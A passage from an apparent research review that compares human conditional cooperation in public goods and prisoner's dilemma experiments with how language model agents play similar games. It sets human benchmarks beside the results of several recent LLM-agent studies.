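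Fischbacher and Gächter measured the contribution schedules of 140 people and found that the average schedule was close to 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution. If everyone followed it, contributions would settle at about 1.7 tokens out of 20. The table compares this schedule with the invented rule and with a group of three perfect matchers and one free rider. In that group, each matcher sees two people who gave the same as it did and one who gave nothing, so its contribution falls by a third each round.

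| Round | Everyone follows 1 + 0.6 × average | Everyone follows the measured average schedule | Each of three perfect matchers facing one free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

A decline can therefore come from imperfect matching, from free riders, or from growing pessimism about others. To find out which matters in practice, Fischbacher and Gächter had the same 140 people play ten rounds in groups of four, randomly regrouped each round. After each round the players learned their group's total. They also stated how much they expected the others to give, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Contributions fell in all six sessions. A straight line fitted to the data falls by 0.64 tokens a round, from just under 8 tokens to about 2.

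That is slower than the rule predicts for the measured schedule, for two reasons. First, people's new expectation was close to a weighted average of what others had just given (weight 0.42) and what they had previously expected (weight 0.57). Someone who expected 8 and saw others give 6 would expect about 7.2 next time, rather than 6. Second, people gave more than their own schedules implied. According to the fitted equations, a player with the average schedule who expects 7.2 gives about 5.3, compared with 4 in the schedule. With both effects combined, an average player in the repeated game gave roughly 0.77 tokens more for each extra token expected from the others, compared with 0.425 in the schedule. Inferring the slope from play will therefore give a different number from asking people for a schedule.

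Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to separate the causes of the decline. When simulated players formed expectations as the students had but matched them exactly, contributions stayed level, so pessimism was not the cause. When the players followed the students' real contribution schedules instead, contributions fell much as they had among the students. Giving every player the average schedule made little difference until the last few rounds. Free riders speed up the decline, but contributions would still fall in a group without them if every member gave a bit less than they expected others to give.

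Contributions fell much faster among simulated players who used last round's contributions as their forecast than among real people. People were slow to lower their expectations of each other, which kept contributions higher for a while. An agent that reads last round's exact average in its prompt and responds only to that number would lack this inertia.

### Do conditional cooperators understand the game?

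A contribution schedule is good evidence of reciprocity only if the person filling it in understands that giving costs money. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West tested this in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) by having people play with computers, which can't benefit from anyone's generosity. The players divided into the same types as they do with human partners. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more, and passing the usual control questions did not guarantee understanding. In Oxford University's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, Burton-Chellew says many of the players classed as conditional cooperators seemed to think being generous would make them money.

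The experiment with 845 people repeated the test on a much larger scale. Each participant filled in the schedule twice, once for a group with three other people and once for a group with three computer players that contributed at random. The instructions made clear that in the computer version, participants' choices affected only their own earnings. Even so, 69 percent cooperated conditionally with the computers, compared with 76 percent with people. Only 7 percent cooperated conditionally with people and gave the computers nothing, as a well-informed, fair-minded player should.

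The 7 percent figure probably understates genuine reciprocity, because giving a computer a single token in any of 21 boxes disqualifies a participant. The averages don't have this problem, and they also weaken the usual interpretation. Participants gave 34 percent of their tokens to human groups and 30 percent to computers, so having real people benefit added only 4 percentage points. As *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* acknowledges, people might give to computers out of a cooperative habit rather than confusion. Participants may also infer from the form that their contributions ought to vary, since it has a separate box for each of 21 levels.

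Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* with two experiments in which participants had more training. Participants gave more to people than to computers, and the mix of types differed significantly between the two. At most 4 percent answered wrongly when asked how much to contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others give 30.

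But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of participants in the second of these experiments still failed the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. It asks whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because each token returns less than one to the player who contributes it, whatever the others do. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people know the right answer when the others' contributions are fixed, but mistakenly think their own choice can influence the others within the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training, so they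 couldn't show that their training reduced confusion. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise individual income and which maximise the group's. This had no significant effect on their schedules, expectations or contributions in a repeated game. If people contributed only because they didn't know the selfish strategy, contributions should have dropped.

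Two-player games also provide evidence of real concern for others. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had people play up to 64 prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs, in which one player moved first. For each second mover, they estimated how much of the behaviour was noise and how much weight the person put on the partner's earnings. That weight was significantly positive for 66 percent of second movers.

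So some people do care about how others fare, but the share of conditional cooperators in a strategy-method experiment is not a reliable measure of how many. As a benchmark for language model agents, that share describes what people do when given this form, but it is much weaker evidence about why they do it.

### Learning from one's own earnings

Researchers dispute whether players start out confused. If they do, they might learn from their earnings that giving loses them money, and contributions would fall even among players with no interest in what others do. Most experiments can't distinguish this learning from disappointed reciprocity because they show players both their own earnings and the contributions of others.

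Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated information about others' contributions from information about players' own earnings. They put 616 people into 154 fixed groups of four for nine rounds. Some players saw only what the others in their group had contributed, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both, and some saw neither. A player who fully understands the game learns nothing new from seeing their earnings alongside the contributions, because they can calculate the earnings from the contributions.

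Contributions fell faster, by 1.7 percentage points per round, among players who saw only their earnings than among those who saw only contributions. By the ninth round, this difference adds up to about 14 percentage points, or nearly 3 of 20 tokens. Seeing others' contributions had a small or negligible effect on the decline. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion from data on 237 published games.

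Other evidence doesn't fit an account based on learning alone. Andreoni showed in 1988 that contributions recover when the experimenter restarts the game, but players who had learned that free riding earns more should have kept doing it. In half of their sessions, Fischbacher and Gächter asked for schedules only after ten rounds of play. If those rounds had taught people to free ride, their schedules should have been lower than those of people who hadn't played yet, but the two sets were nearly identical. Both processes are probably at work, and showing players a running score probably strengthens the learning.

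### Seeing choices and seeing earnings

In *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, Fiala and Suetens (2017) compared published experiments by the feedback players received after each round, to examine what happens when players see how much others earned. Their public goods data come from 71 studies, with 122 treatments and 5,565 participants. They also collected 18 studies of oligopoly games, in which players act as competing firms and "cooperation" means colluding against customers. In every experiment, the same group of more than two people played a known number of rounds, with equal endowments and no communication.

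The table shows the estimated effect of each kind of feedback on the share of tokens that players contributed to a public good. The estimates control for the other kinds of feedback, the group size and the return per token. The last column leaves out the 12 treatments with unusually high returns.

| What players see after each round | All public goods games | Games with a return below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
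| What each member contributed | +6 points | +6 points |
| The group's total or average contribution | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| What each member earned | −12 points | −18 points |
| Their own earnings | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Showing each member's contribution raises cooperation somewhat, and showing each member's earnings lowers it by two to three times as much. These estimates imply that showing both would lower cooperation overall. In a game where each player has 20 tokens, the 6-point gain from showing contributions is about 1.2 tokens per player, and the loss from showing earnings is 2.4 to 3.6 tokens.

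Because contributions already reveal earnings when endowments are equal, the difference must lie in what players pay attention to. Fiala and Suetens suggest three possible reasons. Players may imitate the top earner, who in a public goods game is whoever gave least. Seeing earnings may also make players think more selfishly, or draw their attention to how unequal the results are. The data don't establish which explanation is right. However, in the first round, when players know what feedback they will get but haven't seen any, the estimated effect of earnings feedback is almost exactly zero. The negative effect appears only after players have seen earnings, which fits imitation well.

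The evidence for the effect of showing earnings is stronger than the evidence for showing choices. Seeing rivals' individual earnings also made players compete harder in oligopoly games, and this result held when Fiala and Suetens dropped the studies designed to test feedback. The effect of showing contributions is smaller. In the full set of public goods games, it is statistically significant at conventional levels only after they control for the return per token, and the evidence is weaker still in the games with lower returns.

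Most of the public goods studies used one kind of feedback throughout, so the comparison is largely between experiments by different teams, which may differ in other ways. Only about 11 percent of the treatments showed individual earnings. Few withheld players' own earnings, which may be why the meta-study finds no effect of seeing them, while Burton-Chellew and Guérin, who assigned the feedback at random, find a clear one. Communication might also change the effect of seeing earnings. Fiala and Suetens cite an oligopoly experiment in which players could talk to each other and seeing earnings led to *more* collusion.

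The return per token matters about as much as feedback does. In the same regressions, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 9 percentage points to contributions, more than showing individual contributions does. When two experiments differ in both feedback and returns, it is easy to mistake one effect for the other.

Rearranging who interacts with whom seems to affect cooperation less than theory predicts. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a game in which each person shared a public good only with their neighbours in a network. Average contributions did not differ significantly between five networks, which ranged from separate cliques to random links, although in theory tight clusters should help conditional cooperators reinforce each other. Suri and Watts then added artificial players who always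 gave everything or always gave nothing. People generally responded as conditional cooperators, cutting their contributions next to a free rider as readily as they raised them next to a generous player. Clustering can therefore sustain low contributions in some groups and high contributions in others, and the two effects can cancel out.

### Records of strangers

In all these games, players respond to people who affect their own earnings. Tests of indirect reciprocity have to rule this out.

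In *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans* (2000), Wedekind and Milinski had students take turns as donors and recipients of money. A recipient gained more than the donor gave up. The pairs were arranged so that nobody could return a favour directly, and donors saw how the recipient had behaved as a donor. As the theory of image scoring predicts, donors gave more often to recipients who had been generous. But donors saw only first-order records, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have excused a justified refusal.

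In *Reputation helps solve the "tragedy of the commons"* (2002), Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck combined this kind of giving with a public goods game. Groups of six alternated between the two, so a player who free-rode on the group in one round could lose donations in the next. Contributions stayed high while players expected more donation rounds and fell quickly towards zero once they didn't. The donation rounds let players withhold help from one free rider without hurting everyone else. Because these rounds also made contributing worthwhile for a selfish player, we can't tell from the experiment how many contributors cared about the group.

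Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels compared first-order with higher-order records in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (2005). Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, some knew what the recipient had last done as a donor, and some also knew how the recipient's partner in that exchange had previously behaved. They tested each condition with both a high and a low cost of giving.

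A fair number of people gave without any information, though fewer did so when the cost was high. Knowing the recipient's last action increased giving when the cost was high, and adding information about the recipient's earlier partner increased it further at both costs. People therefore used first-order records, even though in theory these give a selfish donor no strict reason to refuse a defector. They also used the extra context, so the theoretical distinction between justified and unjustified refusals seems to matter to them in practice.

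In *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* (2009), Camera and Casari examined which kind of monitoring helps people cooperate. Groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs that changed at random, with a 95 percent chance of another round after each one. In a group this small, the contagious punishment described by Kandori and Ellison could sustain cooperation even if players saw only their own encounters, and players in that condition did cooperate a good deal.

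Cooperation did not improve significantly when players could see everyone's actions but not who had taken them. It rose when the display attached actions to identities, and also when players could pay to reduce a partner's earnings. Camera and Casari found that people mostly preferred to punish selectively. A player who learns that somebody in the group defected, but not who, can punish only by defecting against people who may be innocent. The result for anonymous actions matches the null result for averages in the meta-study of public goods games. Kamei and colleagues found that even records with names do not always increase cooperation.

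### Being observed

In *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (2013), Yoeli, Hoffman, Rand and Nowak come close to isolating the effect of being seen. They worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted customers to join a programme for preventing blackouts. Joining contributes to a public good, because everyone benefits from a stable grid whether or not they take part.

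In a study of 2,413 residents, the researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of housing complexes. Some sheets asked for a name and apartment number, and others for a code that neighbours couldn't identify. Residents could always see how many others had joined, so the sheets differed in whether neighbours could tell who had. Asking for names and apartment numbers tripled participation. The effect was more than four times that of a 25-dollar payment, the company's previous incentive. It was also stronger among owners than renters, as one would expect if people were thinking of neighbours they would keep meeting.

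Although participation tripled, it started below 10 percent, so most residents still did not join. The wider literature also suggests a smaller effect. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 estimates from 117 papers and found an average correlation of about 0.14 between being observed and behaving prosocially, which accounts for roughly 2 percent of the variation in behaviour. The effect was larger in laboratories than in the field or online, larger when decisions had real consequences, and larger in social dilemmas than in bargaining games. Making people identifiable therefore usually increases prosocial behaviour a little, and can increase it a lot when the observers' good opinion will matter later.

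### Human benchmarks for agents

Human behaviour varies so much with the set-up that a fair comparison with language model agents needs numbers from a specific game. Across the treatments that Fiala and Suetens collected, people contributed 40 percent of their tokens on average, but the averages for single treatments ranged from 11 to 74 percent. An agent group that contributes 70 percent would be near the top of this range. The benchmarks below come mostly from groups of four with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, the most widely copied design.

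| What to measure in agents | Human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Share whose schedule rises with others' contributions | About 60%, with 50–76% across experiments |
| Share who give nothing at every level | 10–30% |
| Slope of the average schedule | About 0.43 |
| First-round contribution | About 8 of 20 tokens |
| Change per round with reshuffled groups | About −0.6 tokens |
| Contributions to computers, relative to people | 89% |
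| Effect of showing individual contributions | About +6 percentage points |
| Effect of showing individual earnings | −12 to −18 percentage points |

Very different populations can have the same average slope. If 43 percent of agents exactly match what others give and the rest give nothing, the average slope is the same as if every agent gave 43 percent of what others give. Researchers who report only averages therefore can't tell whether a population of agents has the human mix of types or consists of identical agents with the human mean. This matters in practice for language models because the agents in an experiment are often all copies of one model.

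Agents' consistency should also be compared with that of people, who don't keep to one type. Baader and colleagues had people play eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Mutual cooperation always earned 500 points, but defecting against a cooperator earned 600 in some games and 800 in others. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27 to 48 percent across the games, and more than 70 percent of people changed their strategy at least once. People cooperated conditionally more often when they had less to gain by defecting and when defecting would hurt the first mover more.

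People change strategy less when the payoffs stay the same, but many still change. Baader and colleagues cite a public goods experiment in which only 37 percent of players kept the same strategy through five repetitions. In another experiment, which measured people three times over five months, half never changed type, and 71 percent of those were conditional cooperators. Eichenseer and Moser found that people who cooperate conditionally in the sequential prisoner's dilemma also tend to do so in a public goods game. An agent that changes its strategy when the payoffs change is therefore behaving much as people do. It is more useful to check whether the agent shifts in the same direction as people, who defect more as the temptation grows and cooperate more as the harm to their partner grows.

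## Experiments that change how an agent's partners behave

Most experiments with language model agents fill a group with copies of one model, so steady contributions could mean that the agents are matching each other or ignoring each other. To tell these apart, researchers have changed how an agent's partners behave without changing which information the agent can see. They have described hypothetical partners to the agent, scripted the partners' moves, and put different models in one group.

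Early studies reached contradictory conclusions about how models respond to a partner's choices. *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 cooperated more with defectors and less with cooperators. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a partner defected once. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana et al., 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were forgiving as long as the partner defected in less than about 30 percent of rounds. These models are obsolete, but newer ones differ just as much.

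### A human-like slope without a human-like decline

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, applied the strategy method to Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The game had four players with 20 tokens each, as in the most common human design. The prompt asked the agent to suppose that each of the other three players would contribute a given number of tokens, from 0 to 20 in steps of two, and to say how many it would contribute itself. Teo asked each question 20 times and fitted a straight line to the answers.

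The conditional-cooperation slope rose with model size, from 0.12 to 0.23 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Each range covers different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The 7-billion-parameter model's slopes are the least certain, since all are within two standard errors of zero. Teo compares the slopes with a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. A fairer benchmark is the average schedule of all people, including free riders, which has a slope of about 0.43. By that standard, the largest model responds to others slightly more than the average person does.

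Teo also had groups of agents play ten rounds, showing each agent what every other player had contributed. In Teo's human comparison data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Among the agents, contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round on average. Teo concludes that the agents retrieve a fixed level of reasoning that their training associates with this kind of game, and that they don't revise their beliefs about the other players during the game.

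The rule used earlier to explain the human decline suggests another possibility. Under it, contributions settle at *a*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the slope and *a* is what a player gives when the others give nothing. Contributions fall only if the group starts above that level, so the slope alone doesn't determine whether they fall. Teo doesn't report *a*, but it can be estimated from the average contribution in the final round, *x*. If the group has settled by then, *a* = *x*(1 − *s*).

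| | Slope *s* | Level where contributions settle | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.18 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.27 | 15.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.57 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| People (average schedule) | 0.43 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

People in these games start at about 8 tokens. If a group of the largest agents also starts at 8, each agent gives 3.4 + 0.57 × 8 in the next round, which is still about 8, and contributions stay there. People who followed their own average schedule would drop to 4.4. The agents could update their expectations fully after every round and still show no decline, because they give more than three times as much as people do when others give nothing.

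These estimates are rough because they use the slopes at one temperature and assume that contributions had settled by round ten. But they show that flat contributions are weak evidence against belief updating. Asking agents after each round what they expect the others to give would provide better evidence. Teo wrote a prompt for this but reports no results from it. Another test would be to make one player stop contributing halfway through. If that player had been giving 8 tokens, the average contribution among each remaining agent's partners would fall by 2.7 tokens. An agent with a slope of 0.57 should then cut its own contribution by about 1.5, while an agent playing a fixed level would not change its contribution.

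Teo has stronger evidence of inflexible play at the end of the game. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another than when the game had exactly ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model still gave its usual amount at all but one temperature, whereas people typically give less. So it seems to react to the general type of game without working out what the last round implies. By contrast, Teo notes that models in a benchmark by Affonso (2026), *Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation*, do switch to defection in the last round.

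In a separate condition, agents could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing the contributions. The largest model mostly punished low contributors. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more, although this pattern changed substantially with the wording of the prompt. As with the slopes, only the largest model behaved much like a reciprocator.

### Generous and extortionate partners

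In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested direct reciprocity by pairing agents with scripted partners in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. The scripts came from a human experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) and set the partner's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome. The stronger versions of the scripts worked as follows.

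| Previous round | Chance that the extortionate partner cooperates | Chance that the generous partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 0% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the agent cooperated | 54% | 100% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0% | 18% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

The five models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Jung and colleagues measured how much more often each model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and how much more often it cooperated after mutual cooperation than after its partner had betrayed it. The second measure is a two-player version of the conditional-cooperation slope, and would be 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an agent that ignores what its partner did.

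| Model | Extra cooperation with generous partners | Drop in cooperation after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with a reminder about the long run | +0.80 | +0.91 |
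| Llama-3.1-8B with the same reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners, while the instruction-tuned models cooperated 3 points less. But the reasoning models differed more from each other than the two groups' averages did. Qwen3-8B reacted to betrayal almost as tit-for-tat would, and Olmo 3 hardly reacted at all.

The reminder was one sentence saying that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total score. Without it, Qwen3-8B often calculated only the current round's expected payoff. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, so defecting always earns more in that round. With the reminder, the model was more willing to keep cooperating with generous partners, but its reaction to betrayal hardly changed. Llama 3.1 played much the same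 with and without the reminder.

Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and easy to exploit, but complying with an extortionate partner also earns an agent more points than refusing. An agent that always cooperates with the strong extortionate partner gets cooperation in about 64 percent of rounds and earns 1.9 points a round, while the partner earns about 3.7. An agent that always defects soon earns only 1 point a round, because this partner never cooperates after a defection. The unequal split may seem unfair, but the prompt told agents to maximise their own total score. An agent that withholds cooperation from an extortionate partner is therefore reciprocating at the expense of its own score, much as people did in the original experiment. The test is a good measure of reciprocity but not of strategic skill, because a score of zero could come from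 an agent that ignores its partner or from one that has worked out that cooperating earns more in both cases.

### Can cooperative peers change a defector?

The same models also played in groups of five copies, with every pair meeting for ten rounds at a time. In some groups, Jung and colleagues told two of the five agents to cooperate persistently and forgive occasional defections. They then compared the other three with agents in groups where no agent had received this instruction.

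Adding persistent cooperators raised cooperation among the other agents by 14 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 12 for DeepSeek and 1 for Olmo 3, but lowered it by 9 for Gemma 3 and about 12 for Llama 3.1. The models ranked in nearly the same order as with scripted partners, which suggests that both tests measure a stable tendency of each model. The declines also mean that adding cooperative agents to a population can reduce cooperation among the others if they take advantage of the cooperators.

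In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) mixed larger commercial models in a public goods game with five players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.32. In groups of copies that could not communicate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 10 tokens a round, Grok 3 gave 1.5 and Qwen Plus gave nothing. When the researchers put one Qwen agent with four Claude agents, the group averaged 19.5 tokens per player. Qwen must have given at least 17.5 on average, because the Claude agents could give no more than 20 each per round.

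Peers' contributions didn't cause all of this large change. Agents in the mixed groups could send public and private messages, and Qwen gave 5.7 tokens among copies of itself when they could send both kinds. The fairer comparison is therefore between 5.7 tokens and the 17.5 or more it gave in the mixed groups. Qwen may also have been responding to the Claude agents' messages as well as their contributions.

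Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a cooperative majority can contain one defector but not two. The results for groups without a manager, an agent who can punish and reward the others, only partly support this.

| Group | Usual defectors in it | Decisions to give something | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude, one Qwen | Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok | Grok | 99.5% | 18.2 |
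| Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen | Qwen | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| Four groups containing both Grok and Qwen | Both | 80.5–90.0% | 12.5–16.8 |

In the third group Qwen was the only usual defector, yet the group's members chose to give something no more often than those in several groups with two. Whether a defector conforms seems to depend on which model it is and which models its peers are, as well as on the number of defectors. But groups with two defectors gave fewer tokens, and giving by both Grok and Qwen drifted towards zero by round 20 in these groups, so two defectors may encourage each other.

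The sample is very small, with two trials of 20 rounds per group, or 200 decisions. The lone Qwen agent made 40 of them. Agents in the third group gave nothing 29 times, so Qwen alone could have made all of those decisions while its peers kept giving. The cooperation rate also counts a gift of one token the same as a gift of 20. With an elected manager, all six mixtures of models reached cooperation rates of 99 to 100 percent, but the threat of punishment could explain that without any reciprocity.

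### Giving where it decides the outcome

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a collective-risk game, in which the effect of a contribution depends on what the others give, unlike in an ordinary public goods game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. A fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

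Huynh and colleagues put one agent with five scripted partners who always gave the same amount. They didn't tell the agent about the scripts, but it saw every player's past contributions. The table shows how many units each agent gave over the whole game, averaged across five levels of risk. The first row shows what an agent would give if it matched its partners.

| | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 |
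|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that matches | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

The first three models give most when their partners give a moderate amount. They give less when partners give nothing, and they also give less when partners become more generous, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation. Some people show this hump-shaped pattern in ordinary public goods games, but here the group's target of 120 provides a clear reason for it. The agent's contribution decides the outcome only when its partners give their fair share. If all five partners give nothing, the group can't reach the target whatever the agent does, and if they all give 4, they reach it by themselves in six rounds.

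These three models therefore seem to give where it is useful. In their scripted games, Claude and Gemini stopped giving almost completely once the outcome was certain. GPT-5.6 Luna stopped on less evidence. It always opened with 2 units and gave only 4.5 in total beside very generous partners, so it usually stopped after about two rounds. Qwen3-235B gave the most to partners who gave nothing, including about 12 units after the target had become unreachable. Grok 4.20 gave about 30 units whatever its partners did, and most of the variation in its total came from whether it happened to open with 2 or 4.

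The stakes affected the models' contributions much less than the type of partner did. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while the probability of disaster, alone or combined with partner type, explained at most 5 percent. For an agent that maximised its expected payoff, the probability would explain half. When asked in separate calls whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but they contributed the same amount regardless of the risk.

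Huynh and colleagues also put different models in the same group. GPT-5.6 Luna gave an average of 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, compared with 19.1 when grouped with five agents of another model. Claude and Gemini also gave less as the number of Grok agents rose, mainly because the group reached its target earlier and they then stopped giving.

An agent that responds to past behaviour can't protect a group from a partner that defects only at the end. Qwen3-235B usually gave its fair share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups with five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups with five Claude agents and one Qwen agent reached it every time, because Claude tended to give slightly more than its fair share, which made up for Qwen's missing last contribution.

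### A human-like decline without human-like responses

In Teo's experiment, a model had a human-like slope but its contributions did not decline. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse. The study repeated, with LLM agents, an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. After each round, the agents saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. The prompts called the two options "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

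Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the detailed comparison. It reproduced the early fall and later levelling off in human cooperation. Because they picked the model for its resemblance to the human totals, this match is weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than it would be for a model chosen in advance. The agents' responses to their neighbours provide a more independent test.

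People in this experiment were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just cooperated, and the relationship was roughly linear. Llama 4 usually responded to its neighbours too, but often more steeply and nonlinearly. On a regular grid, where every player had four neighbours, its chance of cooperating after it had just cooperated typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. After it had just defected, it was less likely to cooperate when more neighbours had cooperated.

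The payoffs may explain that reversal. A player earned 7 points from each cooperating neighbour by cooperating and 10 by defecting, but nothing from a defecting neighbour either way. Defecting therefore earned 12 points more than cooperating when four neighbours cooperated, but no more when all of them defected. An agent that considers only the next round has the most reason to defect when all its neighbours cooperate.

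Agents also varied much less than people. On the grid, the share of rounds in which a player cooperated had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data but didn't make responses to neighbours human-like. Group averages can therefore match human ones even when the underlying behaviour differs, and such a match is weak evidence of what would happen if some of the partners were different.

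### Why models differ so much

In Affonso's benchmark of 25 models and 38 games, the most cooperative model cooperates 48 times as often as the least cooperative one. This gap may not reflect an equally large difference in reciprocity. In a group of copies, each agent's partners share its tendencies, and conditional cooperation amplifies them. For example, if agents give 0.8 tokens more for each additional token their partners give on average, those that give 1 token when others give nothing settle at 5 tokens, while those that give 2 settle at 10.

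*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference of this kind between ordinary and reasoning models. Seven copies of one model played a 15-round public goods game with 20 tokens per round. Llama 3.3 gave 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o gave 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4, and 69 percent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. These models are old now, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

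This seems to conflict with the results of Jung and colleagues, where the clearest reciprocators were reasoning models, but the two experiments measure different things. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues measured how much agents give when their partners are copies of themselves, while Jung and colleagues measured how much agents change their behavior when their partners' behavior changes. A model can give little on average and still respond strongly to its partners. Conditional cooperators that start out expecting little from each other may look like free riders, even though they would reciprocate generosity.

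There are also reasons to doubt that reasoning itself lowers contributions. o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, giving 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting and 12.6 at the high one. Each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 chose the group with sanctions almost every time, while o1-mini did so in 28 percent of cases. The two models therefore often contributed under different rules, and the threat of punishment could explain some of the gap between them.

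### Which agents cooperate conditionally

The experiments that changed partners' behaviour suggest four broad kinds of response.

| Response to partners | Model and game |
|---|---|
| Cooperates more when partners cooperate more | Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters (public goods); Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (prisoner's dilemma); Qwen Plus beside four Claude agents (public goods with messages) |
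| Gives most when its contribution decides the outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna (collective risk) |
| Responds little | Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 (prisoner's dilemma); Grok 4.20 (collective risk) |
| Cooperates less when partners cooperate more | Llama 3.1 (prisoner's dilemma); Llama 4 after defecting (prisoner's dilemma on a grid) |

Qwen3-235B doesn't fit any of these rows, since it gave the most to partners who gave nothing. The small Qwen3 model reciprocated most clearly in the prisoner's dilemma. The two models played different games and only the small one reasoned at length, so size may not explain the difference. Even so, it would be unwise to infer how an agent will treat its partners from the company that made it.

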